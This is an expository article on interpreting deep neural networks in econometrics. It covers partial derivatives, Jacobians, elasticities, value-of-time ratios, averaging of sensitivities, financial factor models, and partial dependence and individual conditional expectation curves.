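# Reading Variable Sensitivities and Interactions from Deep Neural Networks in Econometrics

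## What economists ask of a fitted model

Econometrics is the branch of economics that estimates relationships from data, such as how demand responds to price, how loan defaults vary with income, or how inflation moves with unemployment. Its standard tool is the regression, in which the researcher chooses the form of an equation and a computer fits its unknown numbers, the parameters, to the data. Over the last decade or so, economists have also used deep neural networks, equations with thousands or millions of parameters that are flexible enough to follow almost any pattern. Networks often forecast well, but they do not provide the short table of slopes that a regression does, and economists still want one. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), which uses a network to estimate the trend in inflation, calls interpretability a central requirement for such models in economics.

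### One coefficient, and where it stops working

A linear regression has the form

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_K x_K + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the outcome, the $x$'s are the explanatory variables and $\varepsilon$ collects everything the equation leaves out. If $x_1$ rises by one unit and the other variables stay put, the prediction moves by $\beta_1$, wherever it started. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski, in *Marginal Effects*, a short guide for medical researchers, use weight and height: a coefficient of 5 means five more pounds per extra inch, for short people and tall people alike.

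The coefficient $\beta_1$ is therefore the slope, the quantity the researcher tests against zero, and the estimate reported in the published table. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Portuguese schools, where a regression of grades in mathematics on grades in Portuguese has a coefficient of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A reader needs nothing else from the model to learn how strongly the two grades are related, if a straight line describes the relationship reasonably well.

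The logit, the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes, already breaks this. It passes the linear sum through an S-shaped curve so that the prediction is a probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x_1+\beta_2 x_2)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_1} = \beta_1\,p\,(1-p).$$

In an invented logit for loan default, $x_1$ is the local unemployment rate, $x_2$ is the borrower's credit score and $\beta_1 = 0.4$. For a borrower whose default probability is 0.5, the slope on unemployment is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$, so another point of unemployment adds about ten percentage points to that probability. For a borrower at 0.05, the slope is $0.4 \times 0.0475 = 0.019$, or about two points. Both slopes differ from the coefficient of 0.4, and because the credit score changes the default probability, it also changes the slope on unemployment, even though the equation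 has no interaction term.

So there is no single slope to report. Norton and colleagues list the options: average the slopes over everyone in the data (the most common choice), compute the slope at the average values of all variables, or compute it for one specified kind of person. The slope at the averages can describe somebody who does not exist, such as a patient who is 20% diabetic. The logit coefficients are still informative, because $\beta_1$ has the same sign as the slope for every borrower, and $\beta_1/\beta_2$ equals the ratio of the two slopes everywhere. A neural network has no coefficients that give this information.

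Econometricians call the derivative $\partial p/\partial x_1$ a "marginal effect", but that term is too strong because the derivative describes only the fitted equation. Here "sensitivity" means the partial derivative of the fitted model's output with respect to one input at a given point, and "effect" means the change in the outcome that would follow if somebody changed the variable. Economists often restate a sensitivity as an elasticity, the percentage change in the outcome for a one per cent change in the variable, which *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, writes as $\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X}\cdot\frac{X}{Y}$.

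### The regression function and the network

Linear regression and the logit both estimate the regression function $E[y|x]$, the average outcome among all cases that share the values $x$. For mortgages, it might be the share of loans repaid early among borrowers with a credit score of 630 in a state with 9% unemployment. The linear model assumes that this function is a plane, and the logit assumes a particular S-shape. Either assumption may be wrong. Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke (2016), in *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk*, plot the rate of early repayment against the gap between a loan's original interest rate and the market rate. The slope of that curve changes in size and even in sign, so a model with one slope cannot fit it everywhere. They instead fitted a neural network with 272 explanatory variables to over 120 million US mortgages.

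A feed-forward network computes its prediction in layers. It starts from the variables $x$ and repeats one operation:

$$h^{(1)} = \sigma\!\left(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}\right), \quad h^{(2)} = \sigma\!\left(W^{(2)}h^{(1)} + b^{(2)}\right), \;\dots, \quad f(x) = W^{(L)}h^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}.$$

Each entry of $h^{(1)}$ is a hidden unit, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, called the activation function. The matrices $W$ hold the weights, and the vectors $b$ hold the constants, called biases, which are unrelated to statistical bias. Each later layer takes the previous layer's units as its inputs. Without $\sigma$, the network would reduce to a linear regression, since a linear function of a linear function is linear.

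Most networks use one of a few activations. The ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, is zero when $z$ is negative and equals $z$ otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-curve running from −1 to 1. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a ReLU with the corner rounded off. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so it has no useful second derivative.

When the outcome is a choice among several alternatives, the last layer produces one number $V_k$ per alternative and a softmax turns these into probabilities:

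$$s_k(x) = \frac{e^{V_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{V_j(x)}}.$$

The multinomial logit is economists' standard model of choices such as whether to travel by car, bus or train. In *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018) show that it is a softmax network with no hidden layers, and that the $V_k$ are utilities in the sense of random-utility theory. With a deep network, researchers do not specify the utility function by hand.

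A small example shows how the pieces combine. Take two inputs and two ReLU units:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 1 + 2\max(0,\,x_1-3) - \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-5).$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | first unit | second unit | prediction | sensitivity to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first-layer weight on $x_1$ is 1 in both units, but the sensitivity to $x_1$ depends on which units are switched on and takes four different values, one of them negative.

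Fitting the weights is estimation under other names. In the vocabulary that Kuan, in *Artificial Neural Networks*, translates for economists, a target is a dependent variable, an input is an explanatory variable and learning is the estimation of unknown parameters. Training usually starts from random weights, computes the squared prediction errors on a batch of observations, works out by the chain rule how each weight contributed to them, moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces them, and repeats. Kuan also shows what this procedure aims at. For any function $f$,

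$$E[y-f(x)]^2 = E\big[y-E(y|x)\big]^2 + E\big[E(y|x)-f(x)\big]^2.$$

The first term on the right is the scatter of outcomes around their average, which the network cannot change. Making the squared error small therefore means bringing $f$ close to the regression function on average over the data, though $f$ can still be far from it where observations are few.

A network with enough parameters can also memorise noise, so researchers split the data into three samples. They fit the weights on the training sample, use the validation sample to choose settings such as the number of layers, the strength of any penalty on large weights and when to stop training, and leave the test sample untouched until the end so that it gives a fair measure of accuracy. Cross-validation rotates the validation role through different slices of the data. Sirignano and colleagues used this approach to choose five hidden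 layers of 140 to 200 units each. Athey and Imbens (2019), in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, remark that econometrics textbooks have traditionally spent little time on this step because they take the form of the equation as given, for example by economic theory.

A theorem guarantees that, with enough hidden units, some set of weights brings a network as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region. Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues (2026) caution in *Forecasting with Deep Pooled Panel Neural Networks* that training may fail to find those weights.

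Econometricians worked on much of this early. White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that the procedures for training networks are "inherently statistical techniques" that can be analyzed with the usual statistical theory. White and several co-authors then studied derivatives. White, Hornik and colleagues, in *Neural network representation and learning of mappings and their derivatives*, presented theorems that networks can approximate a function and its derivatives together, and listed sensitivity analysis among the uses. *On learning the derivatives of an unknown mapping with multilayer feedforward networks* proved that least-squares training also recovers the derivatives, provided the number of hidden units and the sample size both grow. Most economists did not take up this work, and Athey and Imbens note that networks "did not catch on at the time".

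### Why the weights carry no economic meaning

It is tempting to open the network and read its weights as one reads coefficients. The small network above shows the trouble. Multiply everything entering its first unit by 100 and divide the weight leaving it by 100:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 1 + 0.02\max(0,\,100x_1-300) - \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-5).$$

The first weight on $x_1$ is now 100, but every prediction is unchanged, so no data could favour one version over the other.

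Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue transformations that change a network's weights but not its function. With ReLU units, one can rescale the weights. With tanh units, one can flip the sign of all the weights entering and leaving a unit, so even the sign of a weight is arbitrary. With a softmax, one can add the same vector of weights to every alternative, as in the multinomial logit, where only differences in utility matter. In any ordinary layer, one can also reorder the units, and a layer of 140 units has 140 factorial orderings, a number with 242 digits. In a linear regression, different coefficients give different functions unless some variables are exact linear combinations of others.

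*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) looks for conditions under which the function a network computes determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. Such results matter for theory, but they would not let economists read the weights as coefficients, since rescaling alone can give a single weight any size.

Kuan points out that the standard tests also fail when a researcher checks whether a hidden unit is needed by testing whether its outgoing weight is zero. If that weight is zero, the weights entering the unit can take any values without changing the fit. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) responds to the same difficulty by treating the network as a nonparametric regression, which estimates a whole function instead of interpreting individual weights. Athey and Imbens think that reading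 a network as one more parametric model "would be missing the point" because the interest lies in its predictions.

Chronopoulos and colleagues observe that a network's output is linear in the units of its final hidden layer, so its last weights resemble regression coefficients. This helps with estimation, but the weights multiply constructed variables that have no names, and they also change when the units are reordered or rescaled. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that individual units come to stand for recognisable concepts. They cite a unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees, and conclude that such a model represents its subject only as a whole.

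None of these transformations changes the function, so every equivalent set of weights gives the same prediction at every point, and therefore the same sensitivities and curves. Wang and colleagues compute market shares, elasticities and the money value of travel time from the fitted choice probabilities and their derivatives, without examining the weights. For this purpose, it is harmless that several sets of weights give the same function. Training twice from different random starting points is a more serious problem, because it can produce different functions that predict about equally well.

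### Three questions about a variable

A question about unemployment and early mortgage repayment in a fitted network may mean at least three things, and the same derivative may be a good answer to one of them and a poor answer to another.

The model question is what the fitted network does with the variable, and answering it takes only computation. For example, Sirignano and colleagues report that as unemployment rises from 7% to 11%, the fitted probability of early repayment falls markedly for a borrower with a credit score of 630 but stays nearly flat for one with a score of 730. This result describes their network, and anyone with the network can check it.

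The population question is whether the pattern holds among borrowers, in the regression function $E[y|x]$ itself. How reliably we can answer this from the network depends on how closely it approximates $E[y|x]$ in that region, how many such borrowers the data contain, and how much the answer would change with another sample. Freiesleben and colleagues criticize research on interpreting machine-learning models for regularly confusing auditing a model with learning about what it models.

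The difference between how a network uses its inputs and how those variables work in the population is clearest when variables move together. If the data include both state and county unemployment, and the two nearly always rise and fall together, a network can rely on either one and predict equally well. It has a definite sensitivity to county unemployment, but the data contain almost no cases that show what happens when the county rate moves alone. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trace a dispute over how to divide a prediction among correlated inputs to the choice between describing the model and describing the data, and they argue that the right answer depends on the application. That seems correct, since someone refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model did with the application, while a scientist cares about a model mainly for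 what it shows about the population.

The intervention question is what would happen if someone changed the variable. For example, how many more borrowers would repay early if a jobs programme cut unemployment from 9% to 7%? Even perfect knowledge of the regression function is not enough to answer this. The function describes how early repayment differs between borrowers in places with 9% unemployment and those in places with 7%, but those places may also differ in ways the data do not record, such as how freely local banks refinance. Treating the difference in repayment as the effect of unemployment requires extra conditions, such as random assignment or the absence of unrecorded common causes.

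Authors easily switch between these questions, sometimes within a paragraph. In the mortgage network, the gap in late payment between high- and low-unemployment states closes once house prices have doubled, and Sirignano and colleagues take this to suggest that home equity can protect borrowers from labour-market shocks. The closing gap is a property of the fitted function and doesn't establish that effect, because families whose houses doubled in value may have been safer borrowers for other reasons. Chronopoulos and colleagues say their network is a reduced-form model, one that describes how variables move together without modelling the mechanism, but they still read its derivatives as showing that school closures became less effective against COVID-19 as immunity grew. Governments tended to close schools when they expected infections to climb, so a derivative with respect to closures may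 reflect the reasons for closing schools as well as the effect of closing them. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026), a study of returns and trading volumes, is more careful and presents its breakdown of the network's output as "model-based explanations rather than causal effects".

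## Partial derivatives of a fitted network

The chain rule of calculus gives a fitted network's sensitivities exactly, so any uncertainty about them comes from the fitting.

### The Jacobian

Write $z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}$ for the weighted sums that enter layer $\ell$, with $h^{(0)} = x$. A small change in $x$ changes $z^{(1)}$ by $W^{(1)}$ times that change. Each unit then applies the activation function, which multiplies the change by $\sigma'(z)$, the slope of the activation at that unit's sum. Since a unit's output depends only on its own sum, these multipliers form a diagonal matrix $D^{(1)}$. The next layer multiplies by $W^{(2)}$ and then by its own $D^{(2)}$, and so on up to the output:

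$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = W^{(L)}D^{(L-1)}W^{(L-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}.$$

These partial derivatives form the Jacobian, which has one row per output and one column per input. Dixon and Polson (2019), in *Deep Fundamental Factor Models*, derived it so that financial analysts could interpret a network as they would a linear regression. Without hidden layers, the product reduces to $W^{(1)}$, the regression coefficients. With hidden layers, the weights are the same for every observation but the $D$ matrices depend on $x$, so the sensitivities differ from one borrower or firm to the next.

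The entries of $D$ are 0 or 1 for a ReLU, $1-\tanh^2(z)$ for tanh, and $1/(1+e^{-z})$ for softplus. A two-unit ReLU network is small enough to work by hand:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1) + 2\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),$$

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the point $(1, 0.5)$, both weighted sums equal 0.5, so both units are on and $D$ is the identity matrix:

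$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $(0.2, 0.5)$, both sums equal −0.3, $D$ contains only zeros, and the gradient is $(0, 0)$, so a small change in either variable leaves the prediction at zero. At $(0.5, 0.8)$ and $(0.5, 0.1)$, only one unit is on, and the gradients are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, -2)$, respectively.

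The example also contradicts Dixon and Polson's claim that, for one hidden layer, each sensitivity lies between zero and the matching entry of $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$. Here that product is $(3, -1)$, so the claim implies that the sensitivity to $x_2$ stays between −1 and 0, yet it reaches 1 and −2. Their bound holds when all units' contributions to the sensitivity have the same sign. In general, the bounds come from adding the positive and negative contributions separately, which gives a range of −2 to 1 here.

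### Automatic differentiation

Deep-learning software computes the same product without writing it out. It first runs the network forward and stores every weighted sum. Then it works back from the output, multiplying a single row of numbers by one factor at a time. At $(1, 0.5)$ the row starts as $(1, 2)$, the weights leaving the two units. Multiplying by the activation slopes $(1, 1)$ leaves it unchanged, and multiplying by $W^{(1)}$ gives $(1+2,\ 1-2) = (3, -1)$.

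This is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which training already uses for the weights. To get sensitivities, the researcher computes derivatives with respect to the inputs instead. These are exact up to rounding, and one backward pass takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one prediction, however many inputs there are. In Sirignano and colleagues' mortgage network, one pass per output returns all 272 slopes for a borrower.

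Each prediction normally depends only on its own row of data, so differentiating the sum of all the predictions gives every observation's sensitivities at once. This shortcut fails if the network mixes rows, as batch normalisation does during training by rescaling each unit with the averages of the current batch. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the slopes are those of a randomly thinned network. Setting the software to prediction mode removes both problems.

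### Kinks and finite differences

A ReLU has slope 0 below zero, slope 1 above zero and no slope at zero, so software has to choose a value there. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), a paper on an R package, sets it to 0, as deep-learning libraries usually do. In the small network, the point $(0.5, 0.5)$ lies on the kink of both units, so automatic differentiation returns $(0, 0)$, yet raising $x_1$ by a small $h$ raises the prediction by $3h$. Setting the slope to 0 can also give a wrong answer where the function has no kink. For example, $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ equals $x$ and has slope 1 everywhere, but the software returns 0 at $x=0$.

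With continuous variables, observations almost never land exactly on a kink. The jump in slope at a kink matters more in practice, because two nearly identical firms on either side can have quite different sensitivities. Dixon and Polson reject ReLU because it is not continuously differentiable, and use tanh. First derivatives do not require that much smoothness, and Wang and colleagues computed all their slopes from ReLU networks. A better reason for Dixon and Polson to avoid ReLU is that second derivatives measure interactions, and a ReLU network has no useful second derivatives. A smooth substitute is $\frac{1}{t}\ln(1+e^{tz})$, which is softplus at $t=1$ and approaches ReLU as $t$ grows.

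The older way to get a slope is to nudge one variable and watch the prediction:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{f(x+he_j)-f(x-he_j)}{2h},$$

where $e_j$ means that only variable $j$ moves. At $(1, 0.5)$, a step of $h=0.1$ in $x_1$ gives $(1.8-1.2)/0.2 = 3$, the right answer. A step of 1 gives $4.5/2 = 2.25$, because it reaches into the flat region where both units are off. Tiny steps fail for another reason. Networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, and with $h=10^{-7}$ rounding alone can shift this slope by half a unit or more. The method also needs two predictions per variable per observation, which is slow with hundreds of variables. It is still a good check on code that computes derivatives, provided one tries several step sizes.

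For a variable that can only be 0 or 1, the change in the prediction when the variable goes from 0 to 1 is a better measure than the derivative. In the stock data used in *Deep Partial Least Squares for Empirical Asset Pricing* (Dixon, Polson and Goicoechea, 2022), 30 of the 49 inputs are dummies for a firm's sector or industry. The derivative with respect to the utilities dummy describes a firm moving slightly into that sector, but every firm in the data is either in the sector or not. The change from 0 to 1 compares two states that occur.

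### Getting back to the original units

Researchers usually rescale the inputs before training, and software then returns slopes per rescaled unit. If $\tilde{x} = (x-m)/s$, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{s}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}}.$$

If the outcome was standardised too, the slope must also be multiplied by the outcome's standard deviation. Suppose a default model has a slope of −0.03 per standard deviation of the credit score, and that standard deviation is 60 points. One more point then lowers the default probability by 0.0005. For an elasticity, the multiplier is the original $x$. Using $\tilde{x}$ instead wrongly gives an elasticity of zero for anyone at the mean.

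Slopes per standard deviation are convenient for comparing variables, but Dixon and colleagues standardise each characteristic afresh every month, so the size of one standard deviation changes from month to month. A standard deviation can also be a poor measure of the typical difference between firms. In February 2013, the volatility of cash flow across their stocks had a skewness of 7.8, with a few very large values inflating the standard deviation.

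Finance researchers often avoid such outliers by replacing each value with its rank among that month's firms, scaled to run from −1 to 1. If $F(x)$ is the share of firms with values below $x$, then $\tilde{x} = 2F(x)-1$ and

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = 2p(x)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}},$$

where $p$ is the density of the characteristic, which the researcher has to estimate. The density matters a great deal. For a bell-shaped characteristic, the same slope per unit of rank means a slope per original unit about seven times larger at the centre than two standard deviations out, because the firms at the centre are packed closely together. It is often more honest to leave the slope in ranks and report the change in the prediction for a move of ten percentiles, which is 0.2 on this scale. Ranking also throws away anything common to all firms. If every firm's debt rises by a tenth,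 no rank changes, and neither does the prediction.

A variable sometimes enters the network more than once, for instance as income and as the ratio of debt to income. The slope with respect to the income column then holds the ratio fixed, which requires debt to rise along with income. The simplest remedy is to compute such transformations inside the function being differentiated, so that the derivative includes every path from income to the prediction.

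### Choice probabilities, elasticities and the value of time

For a choice network with utilities $V_k$ and softmax probabilities $s_k$, taking logarithms makes the slope of a probability easy to find:

$$\ln s_k = V_k - \ln\sum_j e^{V_j} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} = s_k\left(\frac{\partial V_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j\frac{\partial V_j}{\partial x}\right).$$

An alternative's probability increases when its utility rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise across all alternatives. The slope of $V_k$ alone can therefore have the opposite sign from the slope of the probability. For example, with two alternatives, if $V_1$ rises by 1 and $V_2$ by 3, the probability of the first falls.

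Dividing by $s_k$ and multiplying by $x$ gives the elasticity, which is $x$ times the bracket. Take an invented commuter who drives with probability 0.5, takes the bus with probability 0.3 and the train with probability 0.2. Driving costs \$10, and another dollar changes the three utilities by −0.20, 0.02 and 0.04. The weighted average is −0.086, and the results are:

| | probability | slope per dollar | elasticity |
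|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.5 | −0.057 | −1.14 |
| bus | 0.3 | 0.032 | 1.06 |
| train | 0.2 | 0.025 | 1.26 |

The slopes add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. In a multinomial logit, the cost of driving enters only the utility of driving, so the bus and train elasticities must be equal. In a fully connected network, every variable can affect every utility, so the two elasticities may differ.

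The elasticity of total demand is the average of individual elasticities weighted by each person's choice probability, and it can differ greatly from the plain average. Suppose one person drives with probability 0.9 and has an elasticity of −0.2, and another drives with probability 0.1 and has an elasticity of −2. The plain average is −1.1, but if the cost of driving rises by 1% for both, total driving falls by only 0.38%, because the person who barely responds does most of the driving. Elasticities are not useful for outcomes close to zero, such as monthly stock returns, because a small change in a return of 0.01% can be a huge percentage change.

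Economists also use the ratio of two slopes, the marginal rate of substitution, to measure how much of one thing a person would give up for another. In transport, the most important case is the value of time, the amount of money that compensates for an extra minute of travel:

$$\text{value of time} = \frac{\partial s_k/\partial \text{time}}{\partial s_k/\partial \text{cost}}.$$

Wang and colleagues print this ratio with a minus sign, which is right if the money variable is something the traveller wants more of, such as income left over. If time and cost enter only the utility of alternative $k$, the factor $s_k(1-s_k)$ cancels and the ratio equals the ratio of the slopes of $V_k$ in time and cost. In the multinomial logit, this is a ratio of two coefficients and is the same for every traveller. In a network it varies between travellers, which is attractive because a surgeon and a student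 probably value an hour differently.

It also makes the ratio fragile. Suppose a traveller's time slope is −0.010 per minute. With a cost slope of −0.025 per dollar, the value of time is \$0.40 a minute, or \$24 an hour. With a cost slope of −0.0025 it is \$240 an hour, and with +0.0025 it is −\$240 an hour. An error in the cost slope far too small to affect the fit can switch the estimate between the last two values. If the estimated cost slopes straddle zero, with a positive density there, the mean of the ratio does not exist, because the integral of $1/|c|$ diverges near $c=0$. The sample average then does not converge as more travellers are added. In their network, Wang and colleagues found negative values of time for a sizeable share of travellers, and reported a median.

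Another option is to divide the average time slope by the average cost slope, which is stable as long as the average cost slope is well away from zero. This ratio has a different meaning from the average of travellers' individual values of time. If one traveller values an hour at \$24 with a cost slope of −0.025, and another values it at \$60 with a cost slope of −0.005, the average value is \$42 but the ratio of averages is \$30. The ratio is lower because it gives more weight to the traveller who responds more to cost. A government valuing the time saved by a new road may well want the \$42 figure.

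### Signed, absolute and squared averages

A network fitted to 10,000 borrowers gives 10,000 sensitivities for each variable, and papers usually report an average. The choice of average can change the conclusion completely. Take $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly over $[-1, 1]$. The slope at each point is $2x$, so

$$E[2x] = 0, \qquad E|2x| = 1, \qquad \sqrt{E[(2x)^2]} = \sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.15.$$

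The table adds three cases with the same $x$. In the last one, the true function is flat, but the fitted slopes have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| function | signed average | average absolute | root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1.15 |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $10\max(0,\,x-0.9)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| flat, with noisy slopes | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The signed average is the closest equivalent of a regression coefficient, but positive and negative slopes cancel in it. For evenly spread $x$ it depends only on the two ends of the curve, so it is zero for any function that ends at the height where it started. The average absolute slope detects $x^2$ but hides direction, and it doesn't distinguish $x^2$ from $x$. It also makes noise look like importance, because errors no longer cancel. The root mean square shares these faults and gives extra weight to steep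 regions. In the third row, 5% of the data produce the whole figure. It is useful together with the signed average, since its square equals the squared signed average plus the variance of the slopes. The mean square is also the quantity that White and Racine tested against zero.

One of Dixon and Polson's test cases shows the cancellation in a less obvious setting. It is a standard benchmark with ten inputs spread evenly over $[0, 1]$, only five of which matter:

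$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \varepsilon.$$

The true signed average slope on $x_3$ is zero, the same as for the five irrelevant inputs, but its average absolute slope is 10, the same as for $x_4$.

The NeuralSens package reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of the slopes for each input. It accepts networks from several common R libraries, computes the Jacobian analytically at every observation, and plots the slopes against time or the value of the input. Pizarroso and colleagues illustrate it with simulated data in which $y = x_1^2 - 0.5x_2$ plus a little noise, and a third input has no effect. The slopes on $x_1$ have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2, those on $x_2$ stay close to −0.5, and those on the third input have a root mean square of 0.03. They also fitted a network to daily electricity demand in Madrid. The slope on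 temperature is negative in winter, when warmer weather reduces heating, and positive in summer, when it increases air conditioning, so an annual average of the signed slopes would mix the two effects.

They suggest reading a large standard deviation as a sign that the variable is nonlinearly related to the outcome. It may also indicate an interaction. In $y = x_1x_2$, for example, the outcome is linear in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, but the slope on $x_1$ varies with $x_2$. The table in their paper misprints the derivatives of tanh and arctan, which should be $1-\tanh^2(z)$ and $1/(1+z^2)$.

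### An early use: factor models of US stocks

Investment firms have long used linear regressions of returns on firm characteristics, such as size, industry and the ratio of book value to price, to explain why some stocks earn more than others in a given month. In the widely used BARRA model, each month's coefficients are the changes in return associated with having more of each characteristic. Dixon and Polson replaced the linear equation with a neural network, fitted separately each month, and used its Jacobian in place of the coefficients.

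They first tested the method on 400 simulated observations of $y = x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon$, where both true slopes are 1. Ordinary least squares gave slopes of 1.015 and 1.018, and a network with ten tanh units gave average sensitivities of 1.014 and 1.022. As they raised the number of hidden units from 2 to 200, the standard deviation of the slopes on $x_1$ fell from 0.109 to 0.026. They call the resulting ranges confidence intervals, but their derivation treats the slope as random because $x$ is random, so the ranges describe how much the slope varies across observations. For a curved function, such a range would stay wide even if the network were perfect.

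On real data, Dixon and Polson report that a six-factor network for stocks in the S&P 500 had information ratios three times those of a linear regression. The information ratio is a portfolio's average return above a benchmark, divided by the volatility of that excess return. The network also ranked the factors quite differently from the linear model. A larger application used monthly data on 3,290 US stocks and 49 factors from November 2008 to November 2018. They used cross-validation to choose two hidden layers of 50 tanh units, and the network again beat least squares at sorting stocks into portfolios. These results support the network's predictions but can't show that its ranking of factors is right, because nobody knows the true slopes for real stocks, and the simulated test with known slopes used a linear relationship. Dixon and Polson add that they do not attempt to solve the problem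 of causation.

The 2022 follow-up, by the same two researchers and Goicoechea, reports less favorable results for the plain network. Dixon and colleagues fitted it month by month to about 1,000 stocks, over roughly 30 years, and found that it overfitted. They attribute this to the month-by-month method, because a single month doesn't contain enough stocks to train a deep network. Pooling the months, however, would lose the changes over time. When they used each model to choose the stocks with the highest predicted returns, the plain network had a lower information ratio than LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

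Their alternative first uses partial least squares to compress the characteristics into a few combinations chosen to move closely with returns, then fits a network to those combinations. The chain rule still gives the slope on each original characteristic, with one more matrix in the product. The new model's information ratio was about 1.2 times the plain network's, and the plain network's sensitivities were up to about 50% larger. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the plain network was over-sensitive because it had too many parameters. That is plausible given the overfitting, but compressing the inputs would tend to shrink the slopes anyway, so we can't tell from the gap which set is more accurate.

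In both models, predicted returns rise with market capitalisation and trading activity and fall with total assets and the book-to-price ratio. Growth in total assets is among the most negative factors in the new model but only weakly negative in the plain network. Both sets of slopes describe a single firm whose standardised inputs all equal zero. That firm is average in all respects and belongs partly to every sector, which no real firm does.

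Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Large and Deep Factor Models*, train a deep network to build a stochastic discount factor, the single variable that prices all assets in financial theory, and show that the result can be rewritten as a linear factor model. The factors come from features that the network constructs from firm characteristics, so an analyst who wants the slope on book-to-price still has to differentiate the network.

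## Sensitivity curves and rankings of variables

An average slope can hide the shape of a relationship. For example, the slopes of $y = x^2$ average to zero when $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero. A sensitivity curve shows the shape by plotting the model's output against one variable. The researcher must choose values for the other variables, and the curve can change a great deal with that choice.

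### Four ways to draw the curve

Let $x_1$ be the plotted variable and $x_{-1}$ all the others. The simplest curve is the profile, $f(x_1, \bar{x}_{-1})$, which shows the prediction as $x_1$ moves along a grid and the other variables stay at their means. It takes little compute, but it has the same weakness as the slope at the averages, because the average case may not resemble any real observation. Suppose the model is $f = x_1x_2^2$, where $x_2$ is −1 for half the sample and 1 for the other half. The mean of $x_2$ is zero, so the profile is flat, although the output rises one for one with $x_1$ for every observation.

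Individual conditional expectation curves avoid using a made-up average observation. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, draw one curve, $f(x_1, x_{i,-1})$, for each observation $i$. They replace $x_1$ in that row of the data with each grid value in turn, keep the other variables fixed and connect the predictions. If $x_1$ doesn't interact with any other variable in the fitted model, the curves all have the same shape and differ only in height.

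Partial dependence is the average of the individual curves, though it is the older idea. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defined it as

$$PD(x_1) = E\big[f(x_1, X_{-1})\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_1, x_{i,-1}).$$

For each grid value, the researcher sets $x_1$ to that value in every row, predicts all $n$ rows and averages the predictions. Friedman recommended the averaged curve as a summary only when the shape of the individual curves doesn't depend too strongly on the other variables, and suggested plotting a few of them as a check.

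Goldstein and colleagues show what can go wrong with

$$y = 0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2\,\mathbb{1}(x_3 \ge 0) + \varepsilon,$$

where all three inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope on $x_2$ is 5 for half the observations and −5 for the other half. They fitted boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to 1,000 observations. The partial dependence curve for $x_2$ was nearly flat, while the individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group. In data on house prices in Boston, partial dependence on the age of the homes was also nearly flat. Older housing went with higher predicted prices in districts where homes have many rooms, and with lower ones where homes have few.

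Individual curves start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also plot the curves after subtracting each one's starting value, and they plot the slopes, which automatic differentiation supplies directly for a network. With thousands of observations, the curves overlap too much to read, as *VINE* (2019) points out, so in practice one plots a random subset.

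All of these depend on the scale of the output. In a logit without interaction terms, the individual curves are parallel when plotted as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, but not as probabilities, $p$. An economist who wants to know how many more borrowers would default should average probabilities, because converting the average log-odds back into a probability does not give the average probability.

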